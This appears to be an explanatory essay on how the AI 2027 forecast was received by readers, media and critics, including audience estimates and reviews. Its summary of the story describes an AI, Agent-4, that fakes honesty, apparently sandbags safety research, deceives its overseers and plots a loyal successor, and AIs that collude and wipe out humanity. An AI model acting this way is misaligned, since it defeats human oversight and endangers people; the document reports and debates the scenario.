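# How AI 2027 was received: its influence on the media, government and AI companies

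## What AI 2027 is and what it predicted

*AI 2027* is a forecast written as a story. It follows AI development from mid-2025 to about 2030, mostly month by month, and splits into two endings near the end of 2027. In one, AI systems kill almost everyone. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published it online on 3 April 2025. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) offered it as their best guess at how superhuman AI might arrive, and predicted that the technology's effects over the following decade would exceed those of the Industrial Revolution.

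Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can do. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at every kind of mental work. In AI 2027, AGI leads to superintelligence through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, each improvement makes them better at that research, and progress becomes very fast. A "timeline" is a forecast of when a given level of AI will arrive, so someone with short timelines expects it soon.

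### The authors

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, trained as a philosopher and joined OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in 2022 to work on governance and scenario planning. He resigned in April 2024 because he thought the company was putting fast product development ahead of safety. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, which put millions of dollars of his equity at risk, according to the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He eventually kept the equity. That June he and other former employees signed an open letter asking for a right to warn the public about AI risks. The New York Times covered the dispute, so when the scenario came out Kokotajlo was already publicly known and had a reputation for acting on his worries despite personal risk.

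Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the forecasting programme at RAND, an American policy research institute. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. Romeo Dean was finishing a computer science degree at Harvard and specialised in forecasting the supply of AI chips. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, these three and Kokotajlo wrote the content. The fifth author, the blogger Scott Alexander, volunteered to rewrite it in a livelier style. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander (2025) took no credit for the forecast and said he hoped his fame would make people listen to Kokotajlo.

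### The 2021 forecast

Much of *AI 2027*'s authority with readers came from an earlier scenario. In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) wrote an imaginary history of 2022, then wrote each year through 2026 as if the previous ones had happened. He said he expected the real world to diverge from the story quickly. When he posted *AI 2027* to the same online forum four years later, he admitted that he had meant to continue the earlier story to AGI but had "chickened out".

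In the 2021 post, published more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo described chatbots with a mass following, training runs that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and a fight between the United States and China over chips. He also expected developers to stop competing mainly on the size of their models and to let them run longer and write out notes before answering. This is close to what developers now call chain-of-thought reasoning. He was wrong to predict a flood of AI propaganda, an internet split into ideological territories, and new factories that would ease the chip shortage by 2024.

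In his launch post, Alexander writes "He got it all right", but he takes this back in the next paragraph. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) gives a more careful count. A forum member drew 35 predictions from the entries for 2022 to 2024 and judged 19 fully correct, 9 partly correct or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. The share judged fully correct fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of sixteen for 2024, and technical claims tended to do better than claims about society. The grader spent only about an hour on this, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Lifland, who was not neutral. Still, 19 out of 35 is a very good result for a story whose author did not mean each sentence as a separate prediction.

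The editor Clara Collier asked Kokotajlo how far his forecasting record carries over to AI 2027 (Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*), and he answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." He said the new scenario looked less far ahead in years but depended on getting more technological transitions right, including the intelligence explosion. That seems the right reason to discount his record. In 2021 he was guessing the next few steps of a technology that already existed, whereas the second half of AI 2027 is about machines smarter than anyone who might forecast them.

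### The story

The leading company in *AI 2027* is OpenBrain, a fictional American firm that stands in for whichever real one is ahead. Its American competitors are three to nine months behind, and DeepCent, the fictional leading Chinese company, is roughly as far behind. In 2025 AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, bungle everyday errands but start to be useful to programmers. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. By early 2026 its model Agent-1 has made algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in training methods, 50% faster, so a week of work with the model yields as much as a week and a half without it. *AI 2027* attributes about half of all AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power. China, which is short of chips, gathers its researchers and much of its computing power around DeepCent.

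In January 2027, Agent-2 triples the speed of algorithmic progress. In February, Chinese spies steal its weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, and the US government responds by placing military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team. Agent-3, which automates coding, arrives in March. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, equal to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times normal speed. But algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as it would be with humans alone, because coding is just one of the limits on research, and deciding which experiments are worth running is harder to automate. By September the company has Agent-4, each copy of which is a better AI researcher than any human. Together, 300,000 copies make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

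The authors defined the stages of this climb and dated them as follows for the ending in which nobody slows down:

| Stage | Meaning | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Does the coding work of AI research as well as the best human, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Does the same for all the mental work in AI research | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Is vastly better than the best human at AI research | November 2027 |
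| Artificial superintelligence | Is much better than the best human at every mental task | December 2027 |

The date for the coder rests largely on a trend measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person, had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. If the doubling kept getting faster, by March 2027 AI would succeed at four in five tasks that take a person years. AI 2027 said that its forecast up to the end of 2026, which mostly extends straight-line trends, was much better grounded than its forecast for later years.

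Agent-4 turns out to be misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from the ones OpenBrain tried to give it. OpenBrain's written specification for how its models should behave includes a rule to be honest. But training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks, and it can reward honesty only where someone can check. Elsewhere, a model that only seems honest scores as well as one that is. Agent-4 ends up wanting to continue its research and gain influence, and it plans to design a successor that will serve Agent-4 instead of the company.

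Researchers come to suspect Agent-4 because of two anomalies. Its performance on some safety research improves when they add random noise to the model, as if it had been deliberately doing the work badly. Probes of its internal activity also repeatedly detect thoughts of deception and takeover. The evidence is not conclusive. In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks a memo about the evidence to the New York Times, and a committee of company managers and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while DeepCent is two months behind.

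In AI 2027's race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which makes itself indispensable to the company, the government and the armed forces. The American and Chinese AIs then propose a peace treaty that benefits them at humans' expense, under which both countries adopt a jointly designed successor. Robot factories spread over the planet and most people live in luxury. In mid-2030 the AI releases biological weapons because people have become an obstacle.

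In the slowdown ending, the committee of executives and officials votes 6–4 to slow down instead. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, exposes Agent-4's lies, shuts it down, and trains a line of models that reason in readable English so that their overseers can notice plotting. The President uses emergency powers to give OpenBrain the computing power of its American rivals. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, and this time it does what its overseers want. Poverty and most diseases disappear, and the AIs arrange a bloodless coup that topples China's government. Humans stay in control, but at first only the committee commands the AIs, and AI 2027 leaves open whether the committee ever gives up that power.

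### The most likely year and the median year

Many readers took the year in the title for the date by which the authors expected all this to have happened. The modal year, which is the single most likely one, is easy to confuse with the median year, by which the forecaster sees a 50% chance that the event has occurred. When a forecast has a long tail towards later dates (a right-skewed distribution), the median falls after the mode. The figures below are invented to illustrate this.

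| Year of arrival | Chance in that year | Chance by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
| 2029 | 12% | 57% |
| 2030 | 9% | 66% |
| Later or never | 34%, spread thinly over many years | – |

The most likely single year is 2027, so 2027 is the mode. But the cumulative probability does not pass 50% until 2029, which is the median, and this forecaster gives a 70% chance that the event will not have happened by the end of 2027. Forecasts of new technology often have this shape because there is a limit to how early a technology can arrive but hardly any limit to how long it can take.

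In his launch post, Alexander reported that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing. The team kept 2027 because it was still his modal year and because changing it "would be annoying". The other authors had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that the team thought there was roughly an 80% chance of slower progress. Readers of his blog could know this on the first day, but the team added a note on modes and medians to the website's introduction only on 22 November 2025, when their dates were already in dispute.

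Both the starting date and the speed of progress after it were uncertain. AI 2027 gave a median estimate of about a year to get from an AI that can mostly do a research engineer's job to one that surpasses all humans at everything, but described progress five times faster or slower as plausible.

### What the authors wanted

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote at the top of the website that their goal was predictive accuracy. They also hoped to start a broad conversation about where AI was heading and how to steer it, and they asked readers to argue with them. It is fair to judge the scenario's reception by these aims. They had already drawn on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants role-play governments, companies or AIs. They offered $100 to anyone who found an error, at least $250 for an argument that would have changed the scenario substantially,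 and $2,500 for a good rival scenario.

Events will determine whether AI 2027's forecast is accurate, however many people read it. But the conversation it was meant to start depended on readers, and by AI 2027's own standard, a detailed rebuttal counts as a success.

The authors called the scenario "not a recommendation or exhortation". They endorsed neither ending as a plan, and described the slowdown ending as muddling through with the help of luck and optimistic technical assumptions. They asked for no particular law or policy in AI 2027, and published their own policy proposals only in July 2026, with AI 2040. But they did say that slowing down was a better choice than racing, and the foreword to the PDF edition warns that society is "nowhere near prepared" for superintelligence. Kokotajlo wrote in his forum post that he hoped the story would help people prepare, and he and his colleagues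 plainly wanted readers to take the possibility seriously enough to act on it.

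## The website and how many people read it

The AI Futures Project released AI 2027 as a long web page. Three people at Lightcone Infrastructure, the Berkeley nonprofit that runs the discussion forum LessWrong, designed and built the site. The AI Futures Project credits them separately from the authors. Dated headings divide the story, such as "Mid 2025: Stumbling Agents" and "February 2027: China Steals Agent-2". The early entries each cover several months, and from January 2027 most cover one month.

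A panel to the right of the text shows numerical forecasts, which change as the reader scrolls to a later date. Casual readers can watch the numbers climb without studying them, and specialists can dispute the specific forecasts for each date. When Kokotajlo copied half the story to LessWrong, he told people to read it on the website instead because of this "sliding dashboard". Manuel, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, repeated the advice when he reposted the text there. Someone later made the panel into a meme by putting a dancing anime girl in front of it, and a San Francisco bar played the result at an "AGI Readiness Happy Hour".

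AI 2027 puts explanations that would slow the story down in expandable boxes. When OpenBrain's algorithmic progress becomes 50% faster, a box explains that this is a relative speed and includes the time researchers spend waiting for experiments to finish. In the box's example, the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 halves every year with human researchers alone. If AI made research 100 times faster, the cost would halve every 3.65 days. But it might halve only five to ten times before researchers hit diminishing returns and physical limits, so this faster progress would last about 18 to 37 days. The warning that the forecast is much less certain after 2026 is also in a box, so readers who skip the boxes to follow the plot will miss it.

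The footnotes are for readers who want still more detail, and there are more than 40 of them by February 2027 in the story.

AI 2027 lets the reader choose between a race ending and a slowdown ending near the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first and coloured it red, then added the more hopeful slowdown branch. In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research (episode *50*, 2026), Lifland said the team wanted to show what success might look like and feared that a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were. For a while they tried to write a good ending in which making AI safe took longer than a few months, but they could not find one that seemed geopolitically realistic.

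The top of the page links to a PDF, an audio version, a video and translations. People who wouldn't read the whole story can listen or watch instead.

### The research supplements

Five supplements, linked from the top of the page, give the reasoning behind the story's main assumptions. AI Futures Project's *Research* page introduces them:

| Supplement | What it tries to justify |
|---|---|
| Compute | By 2027, companies train AI with 1,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4 and run hundreds of thousands of AI research assistants |
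| Timelines | A superhuman coder could plausibly arrive by 2027 |
| Takeoff | Getting from there to superintelligence could plausibly take about a year |
| AI goals | Superhuman AIs would not have the goals their developers intended |
| Security | Spies could steal AI models and research secrets |

In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander complained that many people had missed the supplements, which he said turned a "cool story" into a "research-backed debate contribution".

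Lifland said on the AXRP podcast that the supplements only partly shaped the story, though readers who found them could assume that the team had built a set of models and then written up the results. He said the team did much of the compute forecast early and put its numbers straight into the story. They also listed possible goals for the AIs and gave Agent-4 the ones they thought most likely. The timelines and takeoff supplements came later and mainly explained what the team already believed, although the takeoff work did affect the spacing of the milestones. Moving the whole story to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting, so the team made few such changes.

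The timelines model drew a large share of the serious criticism, though the team later estimated that it took about 5% as much effort as the scenario. This is unsurprising, since a specialist can run a model and find a mistake in it within a week, but it will take years to find out whether a story about 2027 was right.

### Alexander's rewrite

Lifland wrote most of the first draft in early 2024, more than a year before publication. Alexander joined in October 2024 as a part-time volunteer and rewrote several drafts, including the final one. His co-authors joke on the website that "the fun parts of the story are his and the boring parts are ours". Lifland told AXRP that Alexander had spent much less time on the project than the others but had probably contributed a great deal to its success.

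Lifland argued that a scenario feels more real and pressing than an abstract argument and that people are more likely to finish it. The drawback is that every added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true. AI 2027 had to give Agent-4 particular goals, for example, and Lifland recalled that the authors had put the chance of those goals at perhaps 10% or 20%. They accepted this because a specific guess gives others something to argue with. But good prose can make an unlikely detail feel like a firm prediction, especially to a reader who ignores the notes.

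Some people in the AI safety community distrusted the storytelling because a gripping story persuades people whether or not it is true. The scenario's defenders answered that it had gone through unusually intense technical review before anyone publicised it. The AI Futures Project says that hundreds of people reviewed the text, and its acknowledgements include the AI sceptic Gary Marcus. I expect so much review removed many errors, but it does not answer the objection, because a reader caught up in the plot mostly doesn't see the reviewers' doubts.

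### The year in the title

Kokotajlo's median had already moved from 2027 to 2028 by February 2025, two months before the scenario came out, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

The team held a survey to choose the name. Kokotajlo originally wanted "What 2027 Looks Like", after his 2021 post, and other candidates were "Crunchtime 2027" and "What Superintelligence Looks Like". His colleagues persuaded him that the title should be short and include the year. He has since said that, of his top choices, only "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been better, and he used it as an unofficial subtitle on LessWrong. The web address proposed for that title also contained "2027".

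Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whom the team had consulted early on, later objected that the title attracted short-term attention but would hurt the team's credibility once 2027 came. Kokotajlo replied that the team would probably have changed it if Yudkowsky had complained before the launch. Others argued that the title mattered less, because nobody will hold it against the team if AI progress is dramatic by the end of 2027, and calling the scenario "AI 2029" would not have spared the team criticism if it is not.

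Lifland accepts part of the objection. He told AXRP that the name had helped to focus attention on timelines "more than we anticipated", and that some readers fixated on the exact year or were annoyed to learn that 2027 was not the team's median. He still thinks the effect was good overall, because many people came to believe that AGI "could happen quickly", which is roughly what the team wanted to tell them. This is his impression, and he offered no survey to support it.

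In later discussions the authors said they had thought of the scenario as the main point and were surprised that readers argued so much about the timeline. They should have expected this, because the year is in the title and every section of the story has a date. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander also wrote that he hoped the scenario would make "our 3-5 year timeline feel plausible". His post was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", but the website mentioned that Kokotajlo's median had moved later only in its first footnote, which readers had to open and were more likely to miss than the title.

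### How many people read it

The early audience figures came from Kokotajlo and colleagues, who wrote in a round-up a few weeks after the launch that almost a million people had visited the page. 80,000 Hours later said in its introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo that "something like a million people" had visited in the first few weeks, and the host, Luisa Rodriguez, added that she was sure the number had grown much higher since. In the summer of 2026, Rodriguez and Cox (2026), writing for the same podcast, called AI 2027 "a scenario read by millions" without giving a source.

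The most detailed count comes from a December 2025 fundraising appeal by Lightcone Infrastructure, which reported about 5 million unique users during 2025, 10 million page views and 745,423 hours of engagement. Lightcone had an incentive to report large numbers, since it was asking donors for $2 million and claimed about 30% of the credit for the scenario's impact, arguing that the design had greatly increased its reach. It also argued that 10 million page views would have cost about $20 million in online advertising, while the whole project had cost roughly $750,000.

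But Lightcone's figures also show that the average visitor cannot have read the whole scenario. Spread over 5 million users, 745,423 hours is about nine minutes each. The narrated video that 80,000 Hours made of the scenario takes about 35 minutes, and Rodriguez described it as "kind of a rough summary".

Some visitors may have spent much longer than average and read every word, but the total hours limit how many could have done so. If a complete reading takes an hour, the recorded time would cover at most 745,000 complete readings, or about one visitor in seven, even if everyone else left instantly. If it takes two hours, the limit falls to about 370,000. For 2 million people to have read it all on the website in 2025, they would have had to finish in about 22 minutes on average. There is good evidence that millions of people visited the website, but millions read AI 2027 only if reading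 part of it counts.

An outside estimate exists for October 2025, six months after the launch. Similarweb (2025), a company that estimates website traffic, ranked the site 65,045th in the world. It showed no visit total for AI 2027, but it did show totals for sites ranked above and below it:

| Website | Global rank | Estimated visits, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | 35,273 | 1.8 million |
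| 80,000 Hours | 44,484 | 988,000 |
| AI 2027 | 65,045 | not shown |
| Epoch AI, a research institute | 123,050 | 410,000 |

AI 2027's rank suggests between 400,000 and a million visits that month, though rank does not translate exactly into visits. At Similarweb's estimate of 2.29 pages per visit, this would be about 0.9 to 2.3 million page views. Lightcone's total averages about 1.2 million a month, so the two sources roughly agree. The October estimate cannot confirm the claim about the first weeks, when the authors were promoting the scenario hardest.

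Similarweb put the average visit at 2 minutes 45 seconds and found that about half of visitors left after one page. Visitors can read far into the story on the first page, so leaving after one page doesn't necessarily mean they read little. But the short visits again suggest that most people read only part of the scenario.

Website counts can also be too high or too low. They usually count someone who visits on both a phone and a laptop as two users, and they miss anyone who read a PDF sent by a colleague or the copies on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. They also leave out people who only saw news coverage or a video. Even a few hundred thousand complete readings would be an unusually large audience for a long technical forecast. Lifland told AXRP that the response was at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

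## Newspapers, podcasts and video

### The first weeks

On launch day The New York Times ran a column about AI 2027 by its technology writer Kevin Roose, who had visited Kokotajlo and Lifland in Berkeley the week before. Newspapers abroad reprinted the column, including Malaysia's The Star, which titled it *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025).

Roose described the scenario as "rigorously researched science fiction". He quoted Ali Farhadi, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, who had reviewed it and said it was not grounded in scientific evidence. Roose agreed that powerful AI was coming soon, but he was not convinced that a superhuman coder would automatically pick up the other skills needed for general intelligence, and he distrusted forecasts of smooth exponential progress. He also thought a dramatic story could leave out boring outcomes, such as AI that mostly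 behaves well. He still considered this kind of forecasting worth doing.

Kokotajlo told Roose that AIs would be "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so". His median estimate had already moved to 2028, so some of the later confusion about the date began with this quote in the first big newspaper story. Roose's paraphrase, "in the next two to three years", was closer to what the authors believed.

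In Kochi, India, the Financial Express ran the same text under a worse headline, *A Leading AI Lab Predicts the Forthcoming Gloom* (2025), which calls the AI Futures Project an AI lab even though it doesn't build AI.

Kokotajlo and Alexander also launched the scenario with a long interview on the podcast of Dwarkesh Patel, who has a large following among people who work on AI. The interview had 166,000 views within a few weeks, according to the round-up by Kokotajlo and colleagues. In the same period, Kokotajlo went on Hard Fork, the New York Times technology podcast that Roose co-hosts, and on the programme of Glenn Beck, a conservative talk-show host. He also appeared with Lifland on the podcast of Lawfare, a site about national security law.

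Several YouTube channels and podcasts reviewed the scenario without interviewing the authors. Some only summarized it. One host, Wes, went through it page by page, declined to give an opinion and asked his viewers for theirs. The video received 575 comments. Liron Shapira of Doom Debates, who worries about near-term AI even more than the authors do, called the scenario "quite a masterpiece".

The presenter of the YouTube channel AI Explained, who goes by Philip, was more critical. He thought AI 2027 underestimated China's chances of catching up and the public anger that AI hackers would cause. His main objection was that doing well on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, is a long way from doing real work. He argued that some of the knowledge experts use is private, and that its owners will ration it because it is valuable. He also thought that a system that succeeds at four tasks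 in five is far too unreliable to run anything important alone. Lifland and his co-authors had asked for this kind of debate, and about three weeks after publication he answered in the video's comments that the timelines supplement did estimate the gap between benchmarks and real work. Philip replied that the supplement ignored two of his four concerns.

On Risky Business, the writers and poker players Nate Silver and Maria Konnikova argued about whether an AI could manipulate people as well as the scenario requires. Silver pointed out that good poker players don't let opponents manipulate them. Konnikova answered that this is easy in poker, where everyone knows the others are trying to deceive them, but much harder in ordinary life, where people have to stay open to real offers of cooperation. AI 2027's authors replied that their overall forecast would not change if AI turned out to be bad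 at manipulation.

By late May, the attention to AI 2027 was itself news. Kelsey Piper covered it in Vox under the headline *One chilling forecast of our AI future is getting wide attention* (2025), followed by the question of how realistic the forecast was. She began by asking readers to imagine that AI progress continued at the pace of the past few years for a few more.

### The Douthat interview

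Ross Douthat, a conservative opinion columnist, interviewed Kokotajlo for his New York Times podcast Interesting Times on 15 May 2025. The Times also published the interview as a video and an edited transcript. In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, Douthat (2025) told Kokotajlo that reading the scenario had given him "about two hours" of dark thoughts before his job and his children occupied his attention.

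According to the chapter list The New York Times published with *An Interview With the Herald of the Apocalypse*, Douthat spent about 11 minutes of the hour on jobs, wealth and robots, four on the arms race with China, and nine on the honesty of AI systems and the scenario's two endings. He then spent more than ten minutes on who would hold power in such a world and what the heads of AI companies want. Another five minutes were about hallucinations (false statements that AI systems make up), seven were about consciousness, and the rest was about what people would live for.

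Kokotajlo said that coding jobs would probably go first and that most other jobs would be safe for a while. Douthat put that at 18 months, and Kokotajlo agreed. Douthat then raised the usual economic argument that automation frees people to do new kinds of work. Kokotajlo answered that AGI could do the new jobs as well.

Douthat pressed Kokotajlo hardest on speed. Douthat, who had written a good deal about zoning, pointed out that even a superintelligence with a perfect design for a robot factory would need land and supply chains, which humans control. He guessed that it would take five to ten years to get from the design to large numbers of robot plumbers. Kokotajlo thought this reasonable but too slow, because governments afraid of China would set up special zones without red tape. He gave a better answer near the end, which was that even if the change took five years instead of one, nobody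 would use the extra four to fix anything if the AIs deceived the White House and the companies throughout. This seems right if the deception lasts, but more time gives people more chances to catch the AIs.

Douthat asked how an AI could develop goals that nobody gave it. Kokotajlo compared it to a call-centre worker who seems to want to solve the caller's problem but may care more about whatever determines their pay. Douthat also wondered whether hallucinations were a sign that AI was running into limits. Kokotajlo said that most were honest mistakes, and that he used the word "lie" only where there was evidence that the system knew better. He expected obstacles on the way to superintelligence, and was glad that lying had shown up early, while companies still had a couple of years to work on it.

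Kokotajlo gave many caveats. Before describing the scenario, he asked to add a disclaimer that it was one best guess among many possible futures, that things could go faster or slower, and that he now thought 2028 more likely than 2027. Douthat joked that this meant "an extra year of human civilization". Kokotajlo later said that AI 2027 was a forecast, not a recommendation, and that events like these would be "quite bad for humanity". In his last substantial remark, he said he hoped he was very wrong.

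The transcript appeared under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination", with the subheading "Losing your job may be the best-case scenario". The next day Douthat (2025), in *Will A.I. dominate everything by 2027?*, introduced the episode to subscribers of the paper's opinion newsletter. More of the caveats are in the newsletter than in the headline:

| What Kokotajlo said | Headline and subheading | Newsletter |
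|---|---|---|
| 2028 is now more likely than 2027 | Missing | Missing |
| This is one possible future among many | Only in the word "forecast" and a question mark | Present: Douthat writes that Kokotajlo concedes reality will probably be different |
| There is also an ending in which humans keep control | Hinted at in "best-case scenario" | Present |
| It is a forecast, not a recommendation | Missing | Missing |

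The headline also made a more extreme prediction, with an earlier timeline, than AI 2027 does. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives only in December 2027, and in the race ending the AIs take until 2030 to get rid of humanity. Someone who saw only the headline would also have missed Kokotajlo's correction of its date in the first few minutes.

In the newsletter, Douthat gave three reasons for taking the forecast seriously. Bold predictions about AI, including Kokotajlo's from 2021, had recently done better than cautious ones. Slower progress would still bring milder versions of the same problems. And many of the people who run AI companies believe something similar, which matters even if they are deluded. This last reason gave a political columnist grounds to cover the scenario without settling the technical dispute.

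On 16 May, the Times also ran an article headed "Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Anytime Soon". UCSF NeuroAI Lab's *Radically unpredictable times* (2025), a blog post, described the article and Douthat's interview as "radically contrastive". The interview became better known because Vice President JD Vance soon mentioned it on the same programme.

### Video

The website's "Watch" button links to a film by 80,000 Hours. *We're not ready for superintelligence* (Floyd, 2025) is a 35-minute documentary that retells the scenario and ends with steps viewers can take. Aric Floyd, a former actor, presents the film, which the organisation released on its YouTube channel, AI in Context, on 9 July 2025. 80,000 Hours wrote in its announcement, *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* (2025), that it was time for the broader public to join the conversation.

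The opening relies on the authors' authority. According to the transcript in Coconote's *AI 2027 Scenario Overview*, Floyd introduces Kokotajlo as someone known for being "very early and very right" about AI, then plays a clip of Vance saying he had read the paper. Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast did well, though "very right" is a generous description of it.

The team had expected between 15,000 and 50,000 views. On the third day, a commenter on the launch post, *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, counted 178,000. The film had 8.9 million views by 24 December 2025, according to a review of the video team's first year by its head, Chana Messinger (2025, *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos*). The latest published figure is from March 2026, when Messinger and Floyd (2026) wrote in *New Video* that the film had recently passed 10 million.

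Messinger's figures make it possible to compare the film with the website:

| | Website, 2025 | Film, 9 July to 24 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | 5 million users, 10 million page views | 8.9 million views |
| Total time | 745,423 hours | About 1.4 million hours |
| Average time | 9 minutes per user | 9 minutes per view |
| Most complete readings or viewings possible | About 745,000, if reading takes an hour | About 2.4 million |

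People spent nearly twice as many hours on the film as on the scenario, in a shorter period. The rows are not exactly comparable, because views include repeat viewings, while a website user is counted once however often they visit. Even so, many more people could have watched the whole film than read the whole scenario on the website. A large part of the audience probably encountered AI 2027 as a YouTube video, without footnotes or supplements.

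The film was also cheap, at about $160,000 including staff time, or 11 cents for each hour watched, by Messinger's estimate, though the AI Futures Project had already paid for the research and the plot. She credited the film's success to its cinematic look, Floyd's charm and constant testing of titles and thumbnails, but also thought that the topic does well by default. She noted that a BBC film about the scenario was an unusual success for the BBC, and that a retelling by the YouTuber Mithuna Yoganathan did about eight times as well as Yoganathan's average video. A second film by the same team at 80,000 Hours, about a scandal involving Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, cost slightly more and had 2.7 million views by December. That comparison supports Messinger's view of the topic, although the second film had been out for three months less.

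The film's effect on its viewers is much less clear. Messinger wrote that the team had no good data on who the viewers were or whether they behaved differently afterwards. She guessed that an hour of video was worth somewhere between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. About 97% of viewers who rated the film liked it, but people who choose to watch and rate such a film are not a representative sample of the public. Commenters who disliked it complained of speculation, fear-mongering and the framing of the United States against China. One person who replied to the launch post felt dread that there was "nothing I can do" and asked for later films to offer practical steps.

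Other channels made their own videos about the scenario. *AI 2027: Fact or Fiction?*, a post on a forum for effective altruists inviting people to a discussion evening, recommended the 80,000 Hours film and two others, a 37-minute video from the channel Species and Yoganathan's 15-minute video on her channel Looking Glass Universe. The organisers offered these to people coming to debate the scenario as alternatives to reading the full report.

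BBC World Service released an eight-minute film, *AI2027* (2025), on 1 August, four months after the scenario was published. The film illustrates the story with scenes made by commercial AI video tools. The BBC described the scenario as a research paper that was "making waves in the tech world" and had already led to many viral videos. The next day, the BBC's technology programme covered the scenario in a 24-minute episode presented by Joe Tidy, *AI and the Future of Humanity* (BBC News, 2025).

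### The critics

Less than three weeks after the scenario came out, linguist Emily Bender and sociologist Alex Hanna spent an hour ridiculing it on their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. In *AGI* (Bender and Hanna, 2025), they called it an elaborate piece of science fiction resting on "TESCREAL nonsense, and Sinophobia to boot". TESCREAL is a critics' acronym for a group of futurist movements that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Attacking the source of an idea doesn't show whether the idea is true, but the charge of Sinophobia is about the story itself, in which Chinese spies steal the American model.

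Inference Magazine's *Review: AI 2027* recommended reading the scenario both as a forecast and as speculative fiction meant to win readers over to its authors' beliefs about the end of the world.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, wrote the most detailed hostile review, *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, soon after Vance's remark. He called the scenario "a work of fiction, not a work of science". He liked its purpose, which he took to be frightening people into action, and thought well of the supplement on superhuman coding. But he argued that the writing persuades readers where the evidence can't. Each new Agent is more impressive than the last, but *AI 2027* doesn't explain how anyone would build it. When the technical detail runs short, the scene moves to the President and his advisers, who have seen the new system and are convinced.

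Marcus's technical complaint was about Agent-2's training data, which other AIs produce. He wrote that learning from such data works in mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers. No one can check an invented account of what a war between India and Pakistan would look like, so he saw no reason to expect the same gains everywhere. This is a good objection to the later part of the story, in which AI surpasses humans at everything. It has less force against the first milestone, the superhuman coder, because a computer can check code.

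Marcus also complained that AI 2027 gave no probabilities for the steps in its story, and supplied some himself. If the story depends on eight independent developments and each has a 5% chance, the chance of all eight is 0.05^8, or about 4 in 100 billion. He concluded that he was far more likely to be hit by an asteroid than to see the story come true.

The result depends almost entirely on the 5%, which Marcus called generous but did not derive from anything. With a 50% chance for each step, the answer is 1 in 256, and with 80% it is about one in six. The steps are also not independent, because if AI becomes very good at AI research, several of the later developments become more likely. The calculation also covers only the exact story in AI 2027, which its authors never expected to come true in detail. Estimating the chance that superintelligence arrives soon and escapes control requires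 adding up the chances of all the ways it could happen, including those AI 2027 leaves out. Marcus was right, though, that the main text gives casual readers little help in judging the odds.

Finally, Marcus argued that the scenario would have the opposite of its intended effect. He wrote that talk of imminent AGI helps companies like OpenAI and Anthropic raise money, and that a plot about Chinese theft encourages hawks in the US and China to race faster. He would have preferred an international research effort on safe AI, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN. The worry is plausible, but he did not name any investor who had put in money or official who had changed a policy because of AI 2027.

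Matteo Wong's *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025), published in The Atlantic on 21 August, is harder to classify as sympathetic or hostile. It describes AI 2027's authors as "apocalypse-minded researchers" and treats the scenario as one sign of a growing fatalism among people who warn about AI. The tone is teasing, but the subtitle describes these people as "harder to dismiss" as well as more panicked, which a hostile writer would be unlikely to concede.

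### Did the podcasts shut the critics out?

In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus later complained that four podcasts (All-In, Dwarkesh Patel's, Lex Fridman's and Hard Fork) had "refused to allow me to voice a rebuttal". He described them as fully behind AI 2027, with very little dissent, and thought the White House took its cues from them.

Two of the four, Patel's podcast and Hard Fork, certainly had the authors on. All-In and Fridman's podcast are not on the list that Kokotajlo and colleagues published, but that list was only a selection from the first few weeks. Marcus is well placed to know whether a programme turned him down, but a show can refuse one critic and invite another, so his experience does not prove that all four kept dissent off the air.

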